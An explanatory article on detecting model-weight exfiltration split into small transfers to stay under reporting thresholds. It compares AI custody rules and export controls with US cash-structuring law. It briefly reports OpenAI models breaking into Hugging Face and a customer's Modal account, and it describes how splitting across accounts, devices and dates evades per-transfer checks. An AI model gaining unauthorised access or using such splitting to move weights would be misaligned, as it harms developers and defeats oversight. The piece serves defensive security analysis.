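# Detecting model weight theft that is split to stay under reporting thresholds

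## Model weights, custody records and reporting thresholds

Model weight exfiltration is the removal of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from the systems where its owner permits them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. To help guard against theft, developers can log each movement of weights and require a report or review when a single movement exceeds a set size, called the reporting threshold. A thief can stay under the threshold by taking the weights in many small pieces. Rules that require banks to report large cash payments have always had the same weakness, and US law makes it a crime, called structuring, to arrange payments to avoid these reports. Detecting a split theft of weights requires adding the pieces together, and many of the methods for doing so come from banking, fraud detection and statistics.

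### Weights, checkpoints, shards and keys

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the learned parameters of a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using huge amounts of data, and the resulting weights hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas a finished model can process about 750 words for less than half a cent. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture (the structure of the network), which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND counted one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked and could not be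 recovered.

Leading models take up terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes (GB), so moving their weights creates noticeable traffic, which helps the defender. Weights are also a discrete object that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, whereas the techniques behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, are scattered across code, conversations and people's memories.

During training, developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they do not lose weeks of computation in a crash. A single one-terabyte file is awkward to write and load, so the software divides a large checkpoint into shards, which are files of perhaps a few gigabytes that many machines can handle at once.

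The shards are accompanied by checkpoint metadata, a much smaller set of records that lists the shards, gives the model's configuration and origin, and notes where the copies are stored. It also holds a hash of each shard, a short fingerprint computed from the shard's contents that changes if the contents change. Software uses the list to reassemble the model, and a defender can use the hashes to recognise a stray shard.

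Developers encrypt stored weights, and the key is the short secret that decrypts them. RAND sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. As early as the second level, it calls for 256-bit encryption with every key held in a dedicated management system. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes. A terabyte of weights is about 30 billion times larger, so a size threshold meant for weights would miss a stolen key. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, warn that a thief who has stolen an encrypted backup needs only that small key to recover the weights.

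### Who handles weights, and what the log records

Model weights are valuable only if they can be used, and using them requires access. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, the public service that answers customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, instead lists types of work that need direct access to weights: training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings).

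The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Access to model weights extends beyond employees. Contractors and vendors maintain equipment, and cloud providers often own the machines that store the weights. Software such as a nightly backup job does much of the routine copying through service accounts, which are assigned to programs rather than people.

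AI agents now also act through accounts, sometimes ones that belong to others. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026 also gained access to a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. An access log that identifies users by account would attribute this activity to the customer. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

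The custody regime consists of the rules on which of these parties may hold, copy or move weights and what each must log or report, along with the records they keep. The central record is the transfer log, which should show what was moved, which account moved it, from which device, to where and when. Actual logs may contain less. At RAND's first level, the log need only show which account accessed the weights and when, which is not enough even to apply a size threshold. The second level requires a record of every sensitive interaction, kept in a store that accepts new entries but no edits.

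Untracked copies can also exist at that level, because researchers may put weights on a separate server to work with them, provided the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. Until a search finds such a copy, transfers from it may not be recorded in any log, in which case log analysis cannot detect them.

### Why a threshold does not limit the total

Suppose transfers larger than T gigabytes trigger a report and the checkpoint is S gigabytes. The rule does not limit the number of transfers, so a thief can move the whole checkpoint unreported in S/T transfers, rounded up. Lowering T only forces the thief to make more transfers, while a larger share of ordinary work triggers reports.

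An invented example illustrates this and will be used later to compare detection methods. A developer has a 1,000 GB checkpoint split into 200 shards of 5 GB each. Custody rules require a report for any single transfer above 10 GB. The log records 2,000 transfers a day. Over five days, 20 accounts each make one 10 GB transfer a day, containing two shards, and together they remove the entire checkpoint in 100 transfers. None exceeds 10 GB, so none is reported. These transfers are 1% of the 10,000 logged over the five days, and the other 9,900 are legitimate.

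Thiergart and colleagues describe a related flaw inside AI chips. They write that current designs have no mechanism to stop individually authorised operations from combining to carry data out. In both cases, the check examines one step at a time and so can miss harm that comes from the steps combined.

A cap on the total data that may leave a protected system, by contrast, limits theft even when every detector fails. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives this as the reasoning behind such caps, called egress limits, which the developer Anthropic has begun to use.

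Thiergart and colleagues state that a cap on outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to cross the boundary. Rinberg and colleagues note that companies serving models to the public often move hundreds of gigabytes a day through their data centres. A cap loose enough for that traffic could let a whole 1,000 GB checkpoint out within days. Detection therefore still matters where a company couldn't operate under a tight cap.

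### Splitting across people, devices and dates

A removal can be split in three ways, and each takes a different piece of information away from the detector.

Splitting across people hides the link between accounts. In the invented case, each account moves 50 GB in a working week, which may be unremarkable for a researcher, and nothing in any one account's history shows that 19 others are moving the rest of the same checkpoint. Detecting the theft requires evidence that links the accounts, such as a common destination or shards that fit together. One intruder or one AI agent may control all 20 accounts. Splitting across people can also weaken the two-person rule, under which a second employee must approve a sensitive operation. The rule is meant to stop a lone insider and can fail if the approver is an accomplice, which is why the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce from the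 US standards agency NIST suggests rotating the duty.

Moving the pieces from several devices hides their common source, because software that watches a laptop or a server counts only what leaves that machine. If one employee moves 50 GB from five machines, 10 GB from each, every device counter reads 10 GB although the account's total is 50 GB. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each AI chip in the protected zone prove its identity cryptographically, which would make the device field in a log harder to falsify. Reliable device identities help, but someone must still add up the transfers across devices.

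Splitting a theft across dates hides the total taken, because a counter that resets at midnight doesn't include the amount removed on earlier days. If the developer also deletes log entries after 30 days, the log never contains a complete record of a removal that takes 100 days.

The invented removal uses people and dates together. What an analyst finds depends on how the analyst groups the entries:

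| Grouping | Stolen data in the group |
|---|---|
| One transfer | 10 GB |
| One account, one day | 10 GB |
| One account, five days | 50 GB |
| All accounts, one day | 200 GB |
| All accounts, five days | 1,000 GB |

Adding up transfers per account per day, the most obvious fix to the rule, does not help in this case. The widest grouping contains the whole theft, but it also contains 9,900 legitimate transfers, so a large total may just reflect a busy week.

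Rinberg and colleagues met the same difficulty in a narrower setting, theft through a model's own answers. Their method scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) by how far it departs from what the model should have produced. A defender cannot know in advance whether the evidence will gather in one user's traffic, thinly across many users, or on one piece of hardware, so they conclude that there is "no universally correct aggregation rule" for these scores. They leave the security team to choose the level and time span for pooling them.

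### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide exfiltration into three speeds according to what the defender can still do about it. A fast theft ends before any human can intervene, as when 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so an incident team may have time to notice and stop it. The invented five-day removal is an intermediate theft. A slow theft takes months or years, and by the time the thief has the last piece, the model may no longer be worth having because better ones have replaced it.

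A thief can thus finish sooner by splitting the transfer across devices, but spreading it over more days takes longer. Any working detector forces the thief to choose between moving data quickly and risking detection, or moving it slowly enough to go unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their method would keep undetected leakage below 0.5% of outgoing traffic. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of daily outgoing traffic, that is less than 5 GB a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

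A theft that takes 200 days is still worthwhile, by a rough estimate. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, training an equal model from scratch after t months takes 2^(−t/8) of the original computation. After 200 days the fraction is about 57%, so the thief still saves more than half the original computing bill. After 1,000 days it is about 6%, so the theft is hardly worth the trouble.

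Replacement cost measures only the commercial loss, though. RAND argues for guarding weights partly on public safety grounds. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after its successor comes out, so even a very slow theft of such a model is worth detecting.

### False-positive rate, precision and base rate

Every detection method raises some alarms over innocent events. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent events that set off an alarm, and its precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The base rate is how common the target event is among all the events examined.

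Take the five days of the invented case, with 100 theft transfers among 10,000, and imagine a detector that flags 90 of the 100 along with 1% of the 9,900 innocent transfers, which makes 99 false alarms. The base rate is 1% and so is the false-positive rate. Precision is 90 out of 189, or about 48%. In general, with base rate b, false-positive rate f and a share d of the thefts detected,

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

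If the same detector runs for a year in which those five days hold the only theft, the log has 730,000 entries, the base rate falls to about 0.014%, and the detector raises 7,299 false alarms for the same 90 correct ones. Precision drops to 1.2%, although the false-positive rate is unchanged. Like most researchers who build detectors, Rinberg and colleagues report the false-positive rate, which they define using only honest output. A developer needs its own estimate of how often theft occurs to work out how many of the alarms would be real.

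## What developers and governments now require for moving weights

None of Anthropic's security measures, RAND's recommended controls or the US export rules for model weights contains a reporting threshold like the 10 GB one in the invented case. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and who can open the weights. Until November 2026, a US rule that the government never enforced required a licence to send any amount of the most advanced weights abroad. California requires developers to report certain incidents after they happen. Whether any of these measures would catch a split theft depends largely on what it adds together.

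### Anthropic's limits on access and outbound data

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Level 3, or ASL-3, is a tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that matches security to what a model can do. The tier is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic adopted this protection as a precaution, without having determined that Opus 4 needed it.

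Anthropic considers the egress limit its most experimental measure. It applies to the computing environments that hold weights, where security systems can block unusually heavy outbound traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary. It expected them to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't that low in May 2025. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved detection.

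Anthropic has not published the size of the limit or the period over which it measures traffic. Because the limit covers a whole environment, splitting the hypothetical removal among 20 accounts would not change the total measured, but spreading it over several days might keep it under the limit. If the system totals traffic over five days, the removal counts as 1,000 GB. If it checks only the current rate, the removal appears as 200 GB a day, which could pass for ordinary traffic at a company that sends out hundreds of gigabytes daily.

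Anthropic requires an employee who wants access to the weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. These rules make it harder to steal weights through a single hijacked account, and a thief who works over months has to make repeated requests, which leaves more records. But the second person judges one request at a time. In the invented case, 20 employees could submit 20 plausible justifications to different colleagues, and Anthropic does not describe any step that adds up requests or gigabytes across employees.

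Software allowlisting lets only approved programs run on company devices. It blocks less sophisticated malware but does not measure how much data an approved program moves. Anthropic also collects security events in central logs, analyses them automatically and raises alerts on suspicious activity. It sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch.

These measures take effect on suspicion, before there is proof that weights are gone. However, the alerts stay inside the company. Outside auditors and penetration testers (specialists who simulate attacks) examine the controls, but the 2025 report mentions no duty to tell a regulator about a suspicious transfer. It also lists "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls among the things Anthropic still has to reduce.

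Cloud companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent protections, including audit logs and approval controls for deploying a model. If a thief takes half a checkpoint from one cloud provider and half from another, each provider's log contains only half of the theft. Someone must be able to combine the logs to see the whole theft, but Anthropic does not explain who does this.

Anthropic's later policy moves toward such a combined record. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It also describes a planned "eyes on everything" state for when AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic would then keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by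 insiders, including AI systems.

A central log would hold the entries needed to search across accounts, but the plan does not specify a search for small transfers that add up to a checkpoint. Anthropic sets out such plans partly in a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Outsiders can see some of the progress in the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes with redactions and sometimes submits to external reviewers.

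### RAND's levels and its list of controls

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 adds standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and level 5 adds top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

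Other organisations use these RAND levels as a common scale. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with the fourth level once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It does not commit to reaching that level alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped to add protections, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also expressed their security recommendations in RAND levels. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly tied security controls to a model's capabilities.

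RAND has also catalogued 19 controls for weights, including encryption, role-based access, separate storage and regular vulnerability scans. The catalogue contains no size threshold, aggregation rule or requirement to report to anyone outside the developer.

Several of the controls would still give an investigator limited help. One calls for a central inventory of models in production. An investigator needs this list to know which copies should exist, but it may leave out the intermediate checkpoints that researchers use. Another control allows only authorised users to store and transfer weights. This would stop an outsider without an account, but all 20 accounts in the invented case could be authorised.

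RAND also recommends hashes and digital signatures to verify that weights are intact. These checks detect alteration, so they still pass when a thief copies a shard and leaves the original unchanged. Using hashes to recognise stray shards is a separate task.

### Laws on reporting incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to do so. Anthropic's framework covers how the company protects weights and responds to safety incidents. The company uses this framework to comply with SB 53, but describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

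Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and can face monetary penalties if they break their published commitments, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, weights that results in death or bodily injury. Under that clause, a thief could take a whole checkpoint without triggering a report if nobody had yet been physically harmed. Early signs of a split theft are even further from meeting the definition.

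The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must report such a breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved, and must also report it if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it was. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reads the code as also requiring each signatory's safety framework to explain how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

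All these deadlines start after someone recognises an incident. If the log shows 100 permitted transfers, a developer may not know it has anything to report until an analyst connects the entries. A rule triggered by reasonable suspicion, like the one in the EU code, gives developers a reason to report a partial pattern, but they still have to find it first.

### The US export control on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The rule created an export category for weights, ECCN 4E091. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the category covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. This threshold determined which models the rule covered, not how much data an exporter could move freely.

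Under the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived by AGORA, exporters would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, with exceptions for some recipients. Officials would normally have refused licences for companies headquartered outside 19 listed destinations, which included the United States. Developers could have published their weights without a licence, and models no more capable than the best one with published weights would have been exempt.

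The licence requirement set no minimum amount, so exporters could not legally avoid it by splitting a shipment, as they could with a reporting threshold. But it did not help anyone notice an illegal transfer, because thieves don't apply for licences and the officials who issue them don't monitor developers' networks.

The rule's security conditions came closer to requiring detection. They applied to certain data centres that received chips under special approvals and to foreign facilities that stored covered weights under a licence exception. Operators had to review every interface with direct or indirect access to the weights and determine the output rate each one needed for legitimate use. They then had to monitor the output and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined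 API (a programming interface that accepts a fixed set of requests).

This test compares possible leakage with the size of the whole model. The stricter requirement applies when an interface's permitted output is high enough to release the whole checkpoint within 182 days, which is at least S/182 gigabytes a day for a checkpoint of S gigabytes. For the hypothetical 1,000 GB checkpoint, the threshold is about 5.5 GB a day. An interface capped at 5 GB a day would take 200 days to release that checkpoint, so the stricter requirement would not apply.

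However, the text applied the test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces, each capped at 5 GB a day, would all pass, although together they could release the checkpoint in 20 days. Testing their combined output would close this gap but would also mean stricter access for legitimate users.

The operator had to keep records for five years and show them on request to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. It also had to notify BIS if it failed to meet any requirement, and had 30 days to report chips that were stolen or went missing in transit. BIS would therefore not automatically receive a log of ordinary weight movements.

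The same rule did aggregate shipments of chips. One exception allowed exporters to send a buyer up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip capacity, each calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, the limit applied to all exporters combined, even if the shipments passed through several intermediaries. The rule also defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries could not each claim an allowance.

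The chip rule combined this yearly total with a separate threshold for single shipments. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, and the buyer had to notify it on reaching the yearly limit. An exporter cannot see what others have sold to the same buyer, so the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and BIS received a copy of the certification. An aggregation rule for weights would face the same problem wherever transfers pass through several organisations, so someone would need to see all the transfers that count toward the total.

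The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It did not complete the repeal for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the category for model weights. US export law has had no category specifically for model weights since 19 November.

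The replacement rule adds up computing power instead. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The same limit applies across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two linked buildings. The firm calls the threshold and the way the rule adds up computing power key issues that companies should consider commenting on.

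The regimes compare as follows. A dash means that the text sets no such rule.

| Regime | Quantity threshold | What counts together | What triggers action | Who sees the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 measures | Outbound rate limit, figure unpublished | Traffic leaving a secure environment, period unpublished | An access request or suspicious activity | Anthropic; outside auditors review the controls |
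| RAND's catalogue | – | – | – | The developer |
| Export control on weights, repealed | No minimum amount | Output of each interface, against a six-month test | Any export; failure to meet a security condition | BIS, on request |
| Chip allowance, repealed | 26.9 million TPP a year | All shipments to one parent company | A large shipment or a full allowance | BIS |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP | Computing power across linked data centres | Knowledge that use will exceed the threshold | BIS, through licence applications |

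The government has also used its export powers to restrict access to particular models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms the order, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* is based on that statement. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

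Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, although the letter gave no details. In its account, Anthropic mentions no limit on moving weights and no duty to log transfers. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas the 2025 control on weights had exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed destinations. A custody regime may therefore have to change, within hours, who can open a model, even if the rules for transferring its weights stay the same.

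### The dispute over insiders and data-centre staff

Thresholds and alerts protect weights only from the attackers that the custody rules are designed to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which governed the ASL-3 measures when they began, included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and internal employees among those attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

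The policy also distinguished basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The ASL-3 standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, although Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders.

In the invented case, all 20 account holders can reach the weights, so they all count as sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore doesn't cover the theft if they steal the checkpoint themselves, but does if an ordinary criminal group takes over their accounts, although the transfer log could be identical. One participant in the later dispute objected that a developer that leaves many technical employees out of its standard may also struggle to stop organised crime, because criminals often break in by hacking an insider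 and using that person's access.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, started the dispute on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. He argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. It had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, yet it sent weights to many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

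Habryka did not consider such a theft likely. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. His complaint was about what Anthropic had promised, and a low probability of attack does not resolve it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, with no exception for cloud providers. He later told Habryka that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA to support a broad meaning of "insider". He added that at current capability levels he worried mainly about individual terrorists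 and small groups, and that theft by a cloud company would add little to that risk.

Habryka objected that almost nobody would think of another company's employees as Anthropic's insiders. He estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. He then acknowledged that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone authorised to access the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the policy referred to the systems that process them.

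If access to the systems is enough to make someone a sophisticated insider, Anthropic's standard excludes many people at other companies. If only authorised access to the weights counts, most data-centre staff and executives are not sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorisation would find it quite difficult to remove the weights, but said he was not confident.

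Another participant supported that guess by citing Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon designed it so that no Amazon employee can access customer data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and cited a paper in which Anthropic itself set out what data centres would need to resist such attackers. The NCC review is good evidence about ordinary employees, but weaker evidence about a team that can modify the machines with an executive's help. It also covers only Amazon's system, while Anthropic's models also run at Google and Microsoft.

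Karnofsky said he would press for a clearer policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes the goal by the harm a theft could enable. At the lowest capability threshold, a developer should show that stolen weights would not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the threat Karnofsky had emphasised. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers have controls or monitoring strong enough to cover employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

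## How the law on cash reporting deals with split transactions

Banks in the United States have worked under a reporting threshold for more than half a century, and the law on cash already addresses split transactions in ways that the rules for weights do not. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add up smaller ones that a person makes on the same day. Deliberately splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime called structuring, even if the splits are spread over many days and banks so that the daily total misses them.

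### The $10,000 report and the aggregation rule

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were using banks more. The Act let the Treasury decide which cash transactions banks should report, and the Treasury chose those above $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Treasury could have required customers to report too, but put the duty on banks alone. The bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) whether or not it suspects anything.

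The aggregation rule, section 1010.313 of the Treasury's regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day (eCFR, *Aggregation*). The bank combines transactions from all its US branches but totals cash paid in and cash paid out separately. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same business day, a bank that knows about both deposits must report $11,000. Cash deposited at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

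This rule began as an instruction printed on the report form. The Treasury then wrote it into the regulations, according to a 1987 notice in the archive of FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers.

The rule has gaps. A bank does not add $9,000 in cash on Monday to $9,000 on Tuesday, and it does not add together different people's cash unless they act for the same person. In an example from BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), a wife deposits $4,000 in a couple's joint account and her husband deposits $7,000 in a business account on the same day. The total is $11,000, but if the business is a separate legal entity, the bank files no report because the two deposits have different depositors and different beneficiaries.

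Companies with a common owner are harder to classify. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, addressed them in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012), which builds on an earlier ruling about a man who regularly paid the expenses of two of his incorporated businesses from the account of a third. Such payments are evidence that companies with separate accounts and tax numbers are really one customer.

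Other cash rules combine transactions differently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires a car dealer or jeweller to report more than $10,000 received in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions", so the test depends on how the payments are connected. For cash that crosses the border, the definition reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1010* normally covers one calendar day, but it extends to "one or more days" if the purpose is to evade the report. Both ideas are useful for weights, since removing them can take much longer than a day.

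### Structuring and the duty to report suspicion

Guidance from FinCEN and four banking regulators (FinCEN, 2025) explains that a person is structuring if they conduct cash transactions, alone or with others, to evade the currency transaction report (CTR) requirement. The transactions can be of any amount and can take place at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The total doesn't have to exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any single day.

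The definition of structuring therefore covers most of what the aggregation rule misses. Two deposits of $9,000 on successive days don't require a CTR. They are still structuring if the depositor split $18,000 to avoid a CTR, but not if the depositor simply earned $9,000 each day.

Section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to structure transactions, attempt to do so, help someone else do so, or cause a bank to omit a report or file a false one. The maximum prison sentence is five years. It rises to ten, and the maximum fine doubles, if the offender breaks another US law at the same time or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

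Banks must also look for structuring. According to FinCEN, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction involves or aggregates at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed it to evade a reporting requirement. That is half the CTR threshold, so a bank may have to report a suspicious pattern even if the total is under $10,000. The bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

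The CTR thus requires arithmetic but no judgement about the customer, the SAR requires suspicion, and a conviction requires proof of purpose.

### How splitting became a crime

Before 1986 no statute expressly prohibited structuring, so prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from a federal agency and against causing someone else to commit an offence. In *Tobon-Builes* (1983), the defendant used about $185,200 in cash to buy about 21 cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and some under false names. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that the general laws covered this.

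Other appeals judges disagreed and refused to punish splitting in *Anzalone* (1985), *Varbel* (1986) and *Denemark* (1986), either because customers had no legal duty to avoid it or because the general laws covered only limited forms of it. The Eleventh Circuit decided both *Denemark* and *Tobon-Builes*, so even one court did not treat every split alike.

Congress responded by making structuring a crime in section 5324, part of the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. *Structuring*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, describes the crime as a response to drug traffickers who laundered money by splitting up their cash conversions.

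A Senate committee explained the crime with an example that Justice Harry Blackmun quoted in his *Ratzlaf* dissent. A person turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days. This is an offence if the person does it to prevent the banks from reporting, but not if the person has any other reason. Splitting $2,000 into four payments of $500 would not be an offence, because nobody would have had to report the full $2,000.

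In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 on credit in an evening of blackjack at a casino in Reno. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cheques for $9,500 each, every one from a different bank, and paid off $76,000 of the debt. According to Blackmun, Ratzlaf later gave three other people cash to buy more cheques. Splitting a transaction among several people is called smurfing.

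A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four. The penalty provision then applied only to people who "willfully" broke the law. Ginsburg concluded that prosecutors had to prove both that Ratzlaf meant to avoid the banks' reports and that he knew structuring was illegal.

Ginsburg argued that people sometimes split cash for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thought a report would increase her risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 decision on a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court had said a person could legally avoid the duty by writing two $10 cheques.

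Blackmun rejected the tax comparison because the tax system accepts some avoidance, whereas evading a CTR deprives the government of the information the rule exists to collect. He added that anyone who deliberately evades the report must already know that the law regulates cash, and he warned that proving knowledge of the structuring ban would be "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg replied that juries could infer this knowledge from a defendant's conduct, as they already did for other reporting offences.

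After the decision, the U.S. Department of Justice had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew about the ban. Courts also applied the decision retroactively and received a large number of petitions from people already convicted. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring in September 1994, eight months after the ruling.

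Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report. This requires proof that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report, since nobody can intend to evade a rule they don't know about. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. They also don't have to show that the cash came from crime, which the government never claimed in Ratzlaf's case.

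### Changes in 2025 and 2026

FinCEN's October 2025 guidance states that a transaction or series of transactions at or near the $10,000 reporting threshold does not by itself require a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is evading the cash report. FinCEN says this clarifies existing law, and banks may still use automated monitoring. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, had called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

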